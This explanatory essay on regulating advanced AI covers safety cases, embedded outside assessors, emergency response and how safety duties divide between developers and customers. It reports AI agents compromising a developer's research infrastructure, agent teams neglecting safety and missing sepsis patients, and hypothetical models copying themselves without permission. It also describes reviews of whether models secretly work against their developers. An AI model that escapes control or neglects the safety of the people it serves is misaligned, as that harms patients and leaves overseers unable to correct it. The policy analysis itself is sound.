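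Teams usually gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The ranking was different on a second job, in which the agents had to build a program that recommends news articles and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps between 12 and 17. A developer who tested Mythos Preview only on the news task would have had no warning of how its teams would handle the patients.

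In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who tended to stay within their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. After they accounted for those three behaviours, the average gap across the models fell from 24 points to 4.

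That is good evidence for the explanation in the sepsis task, but it is a statistical association, and the researchers used another AI model to identify the behaviours in the agents' transcripts. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review one another's code. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the system's safety and authorized to change any module. In the sepsis task, teams with both measures caught an average of 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. The safety lead alone added 26 points, and the specification alone added 15. In separate consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores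 of teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's score.

A rule requiring agents to check each other's work would have been easy to enforce but would have achieved little in this study. Requiring a safety lead would have achieved more. But the study covers only Anthropic's models, and the sepsis and news tasks had deliberately incompatible goals. It therefore gives stronger support for a general duty to make someone responsible for the whole system than for detailed rules on how to organise a team. It also shows that a customer who runs a team of agents can't rely on the developer's tests of a single agent.

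### Principles first, specific rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep the risks from advanced models at an acceptable level, and make them more specific as safety practices mature. Meanwhile, regulators and outside experts would supervise developers closely, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise.

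The researchers asked how specific a requirement could be for each of nine safety practices, and who should specify it. Regulators could already list the facts that developers must report about a model. For checks on training data, they preferred a broad principle, because nobody fully understood how a dataset might make a model dangerous.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions. One is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, which was still true in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted that the field lacked good ways to understand and oversee many AI agents working together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

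Schuett and colleagues also assumed that many safety practices were still immature. Most companies' safety frameworks now follow a common method, but measurement remains difficult. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to treat the model's attempts.

Another assumption is that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, since they have the models, the money and many of the leading researchers. The study of agent teams partly supports this. Researchers from Harvard University, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic carried it out, with support from an Anthropic programme. Outsiders can evidently help to invent good tests, but they may need a company's support to run them. This is as much a reason to give outsiders access as to leave safety practices to developers.

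The researchers expected developers' interests to differ from the public's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company put growth ahead of safety and that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But conflicting interests don't clearly favour either approach, because a company can exploit a vague principle or a gap in a precise rule.

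The assumption that regulators have little expertise and information remains plausible. The assumption that they can still judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules seems weaker after the OpenAI investigation. The three researchers had six days on site, spread over several visits, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. A new government office will struggle to judge a whole company if specialists have trouble reconstructing one incident.

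The last assumption, that developers can cope with uncertain requirements because they are few and rich, is true of the largest companies but not of most organisations that use their models. A small clinic can't hire a team to work out what "acceptable risk" means. Even if broad principles suit developers, their customers need more definite instructions.

Lawmakers have so far adopted the flexibility in this proposal more fully than the supervision. Under the three state laws, companies choose their own danger thresholds, and no regulator has to review those choices before a release.

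Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators could start with specific rules and move towards principles later, as American nuclear regulation did with rules written by the regulator's own experts. They thought this might suit AI if adequate safety measures existed and officials could describe them, if people outside the companies could improve those measures, and if legal certainty was especially important. A regulator could apply these tests to one requirement at a time. Officials already know how to write a rule on incident reports, but nobody has shown at what level of capability a company should stop development.

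### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case is one way to make a broad principle testable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a company's safety framework because a safety case covers a single system. Like an offshore safety case, it sets out claims, arguments and evidence, and it also states the scope within which the argument holds.

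In their illustration, the objective is to keep the annual chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The scope is an online service open to anyone with a free account, where an AI monitor reports suspected misuse to staff. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Test results, expert opinion and a report from outside testers support this. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

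Confirming so low a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million safe years, even if the rate stayed constant, so the case depends instead on the argument and on tests of the model.

The objective also has to specify whether it covers each deployment or all of a model's deployments together. Suppose 10,000 customers use a model, and a regulator allows each deployment a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing such a disaster. If every deployment used its full allowance, the total chance would be about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 10,000 times the limit, even though every customer complied. A limit on catastrophic risk should therefore cover all of a model's deployments together. Only the developer is likely to know how many there are, and even the developer can't count the copies of a model it has published for download.

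It is becoming harder to argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Tests in August 2026 indicated that OpenAI's Astra model could have advanced hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For such a model, a developer must argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to show either reliably for much more dangerous models. These arguments also depend more on how the model is deployed than the argument from weakness does. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests on the developer's website can't stop someone who has downloaded the model and removed the filter.

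Buhl and colleagues list six conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules:

- Experts can't say with confidence which precautions would be enough.
- Rules are slow to change.
- Developers know much more than regulators.
- The risk is high.
- The requirement covers few developers.
- Those developers can afford the work.

The first three conditions still broadly hold. On the fourth, the researchers noted in 2024 that experts disagreed about the danger but that high risk was hard to rule out. The incidents of 2026 make a loss of control more plausible than it was then, though they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The last two conditions hold for companies that train the most advanced models, but not for the far larger number of organisations that use them. A safety case therefore suits each advanced model, but not each customer's deployment unless the possible harm is very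 large.

The researchers acknowledge that safety cases have had drawbacks in other industries, including weak reviews, secrecy and little empirical evidence that the cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) adds that AI companies lack a systematic method for finding hazards, so even a well-argued safety case may leave out a hazard that nobody thought of. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring every developer to use some systematic method, while letting the argument in each safety case be specific to the model.

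Companies have begun to use something similar to safety-case review. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one argument in an Anthropic risk report, about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. METR released both its original review and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Unlike in a safety-case regime, no regulator had to accept the argument before Anthropic could use the model.

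### Who could do the assessing

Tailored requirements need people who can assess each case, and developers have started giving some of them internal access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company laptops and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

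Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has a similar place inside the company but less authority than a bank regulator. Anthropic chose METR, which a bank can't do with its regulator, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for assessors. In the lowest tier, an assessor examines a narrow question and needs permission to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access.

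On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of a model's alignment after its main training |
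| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how such an agreement can limit what the public learns. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

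In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors the same kind of access as employees, but critics say the agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

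Regulators could standardise the terms of assessments even if the assessments differ. In October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. None of this depends on the model under review. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. A delay is reasonable if publication would help attackers, but it needs a fixed limit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for conflicts of interest and disputes, which a regulator could make the same for every company.

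The supply of assessors is a harder limit. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months, or roughly 100 person-weeks, on a few questions about one developer. At one person-week per deployment, the same effort would cover about 100 customers, and a popular model may have many thousands of business customers. Assessors can study each leading developer and a small number of dangerous deployments, but most customers will need requirements they can follow without an individual review.

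### Responding to an AI emergency

Requirements for emergency response can be more uniform than those for prevention, because officials who receive an incident report need to know how serious the incident is, whom to call and who can stop the system, whatever the model was doing.

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later that year, a national standards committee updated its guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

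This resembles the general emergency plan that Quarantelli recommended, with AI as one more hazard. It is less complete than it looks because the guidelines aren't binding and, as Zhang and colleagues observe, Chinese rules have mainly addressed harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that China also require the leading developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks.

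A shared severity scale will do little for public safety unless its levels trigger actions, as declaring a general emergency does at an American nuclear plant. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to suspend outside access as soon as it believes an agent is attacking other companies' systems.

Speed also depends on how information reaches the people in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the US government would need if it took over the development of AI that matches human abilities. The paper suggests copying a system for urgent intelligence, created in 1959, that in its first year cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It also proposes letting either technical staff or leaders trigger an emergency pause, and requiring staff to report a dangerous capability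 well before it reached the level that would stop work.

These ideas would also suit a private company. The engineers who first notice a problem may be unable to reach an executive at 3 a.m., and the executive may hesitate because a shutdown costs money. A uniform rule could require every developer to have someone of its choosing on duty with authority to stop a model, and could protect that person from punishment for a reasonable mistake.

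A safety case could also include the emergency plan. The developer would then have to say what happens if each main claim proves false. For example, if the case depends on a filter, the plan would specify who disables the service when the filter fails, and how quickly. The developer might use the promise of a fast response to justify weaker prevention. Reviewers could guard against this by judging the preventive measures first, without giving credit for the response. Responders would also need a separate copy of the plan, since much of the safety case may be confidential.

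Companies and governments have some experience stopping AI systems. In February 2024 Google paused the Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after it produced faulty content. In early 2026 Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies. China's computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data.

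A harder test came on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI stopped a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that some work later resumed under tighter security, but that reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, their share of its computing chips fell by about 59 per cent in a week, but a rise of about 17 per cent in other models' allocation offset most of the fall. OpenAI could evidently restrict one group of models quickly, though much of its other research carried on.

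In all these cases, someone still controlled the system and could turn it off. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how a developer would work with a hospital or a grid operator during an emergency, or of what anyone could do about a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated incident, and suggest that companies providing computing power could cut off a model that was copying itself without permission. A joint exercise would show whether those companies could find the right computers in time.

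### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer releases a model and three organisations use it. The developer itself uses the model to run a public chatbot. A software company gives the model access to the live systems of a client hospital. A university laboratory uses it to plan experiments and operate equipment.

The chatbot reaches the most people but can act only through them. Suppose it has 10 million conversations a day, and one in a million is an attempt to get help with a weapon. That is 10 attempts a day. If the developer's safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, about 37 a year still succeed. The safeguards depend little on where each user lives, so the developer can test and improve them once for everyone, but a flaw in them also affects every user at once.

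The coding agent has few users, but it can change the hospital's systems directly. If it acts every two seconds and staff take ten minutes to notice a fault and stop it, it will have taken 300 actions. If the agent can only read files, it will have changed nothing, though it may have seen confidential records. If it can delete files, the damage depends on the hospital's backups. A hospital that backs up its records every midnight and loses them at 6 p.m. loses 18 hours of data. The developer doesn't know the backup schedule, so it can't write this part of the plan.

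The danger in a biology laboratory depends mostly on which organisms it keeps. A mistake with baker's yeast may ruin an experiment, while the same mistake with a dangerous virus could infect the staff. The laboratory needs a biosafety officer and a hospital that knows which organisms are there, but neither would be much help in an emergency involving a chatbot.

Every operator should be able to stop its system, but the software company and the laboratory must also work out how to do it safely. The developer can stop the chatbot at once, and the main effect will be to annoy users. If the software company stops the coding agent halfway through moving patients' records to a new database, doctors may be unable to open the records in either database. In the laboratory, a heater may keep running after the model that set its temperature has stopped.

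A regulator could divide these duties between the developer and its customers by treating the model's safety case as a generic finding. The developer would show that the model was safe enough within stated limits, such as a requirement for a person to approve any change to a live system. Customers who stayed within those limits could rely on the finding. The hospital's software company would need its own assessment if it wanted the agent to work without a person's approval. The regulator could reopen the finding for all customers if an incident revealed a flaw in the model.

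Customers could then fall into three classes according to what the system can change. In the lowest class, the system only gives information. In the middle class, it can make easily reversible changes. In the highest, it can cause physical harm or irreversible changes. The laboratory with yeast might be in the middle class and the one with the virus in the highest. A customer could change class without changing the model, as a shop might by letting its chatbot issue refunds. Each customer would therefore have to check its class whenever it gave the system new powers.

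The table sorts the main parts of the plan on this basis.

| Part of the plan | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels, report forms and emergency contacts | Common | Officials must be able to compare reports and reach someone in any setting |
| Authority to stop the system | Common | Every operator needs it, though each chooses who holds it |
| Terms for outside assessors | Common | Private interviews and disclosed redactions don't depend on the model |
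| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Graded by the model's general capability | The results apply to every copy, and stronger models need more tests |
| Protection of model weights | Graded by capability | Theft of a stronger model could do more harm, whoever its customers are |
| Safety lead and system-wide specification | Graded; required for teams of agents | Teams can overlook dangers that a single agent would catch |
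| Outside review of a deployment | Graded by what the system can change | There are too few assessors to examine every customer |
| Permissions and human approval | Case by case outside the developer's limits | The damage depends on the customer's own systems |
| Safe shutdown and recovery | Case by case in the two higher classes | An abrupt stop can itself cause harm |
| Local responders | Case by case in the highest class | They need to know the people, equipment and materials on the spot |

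The software company and the laboratory could use the same template for the last three rows, but each would have to fill it in for itself. An inspector could check for a copied plan by asking the hospital's night staff which records they would restore first.

The division of duties changes if the developer publishes the weights, because it can no longer monitor conversations, withdraw the model or make users respect the limits in its safety case. Some users, such as hospitals, would still be identifiable operators with duties of their own, but others would be anonymous. The developer's assessment before release would therefore have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and use the model in the most dangerous setting it could plausibly reach. It may be easy to show that a weak model would be safe even then. If a model could give real help with a biological weapon, no customer's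 plan could make up for a mistake in the developer's assessment.

Regulators should also move some entries in the table as they gain experience. If assessors examine 50 coding agents and ask for the same approval step every time, the regulator can require that step for the whole class and free the assessors for other work. A new kind of agent might need individual review again, even if it does a job that older systems have done safely for years.
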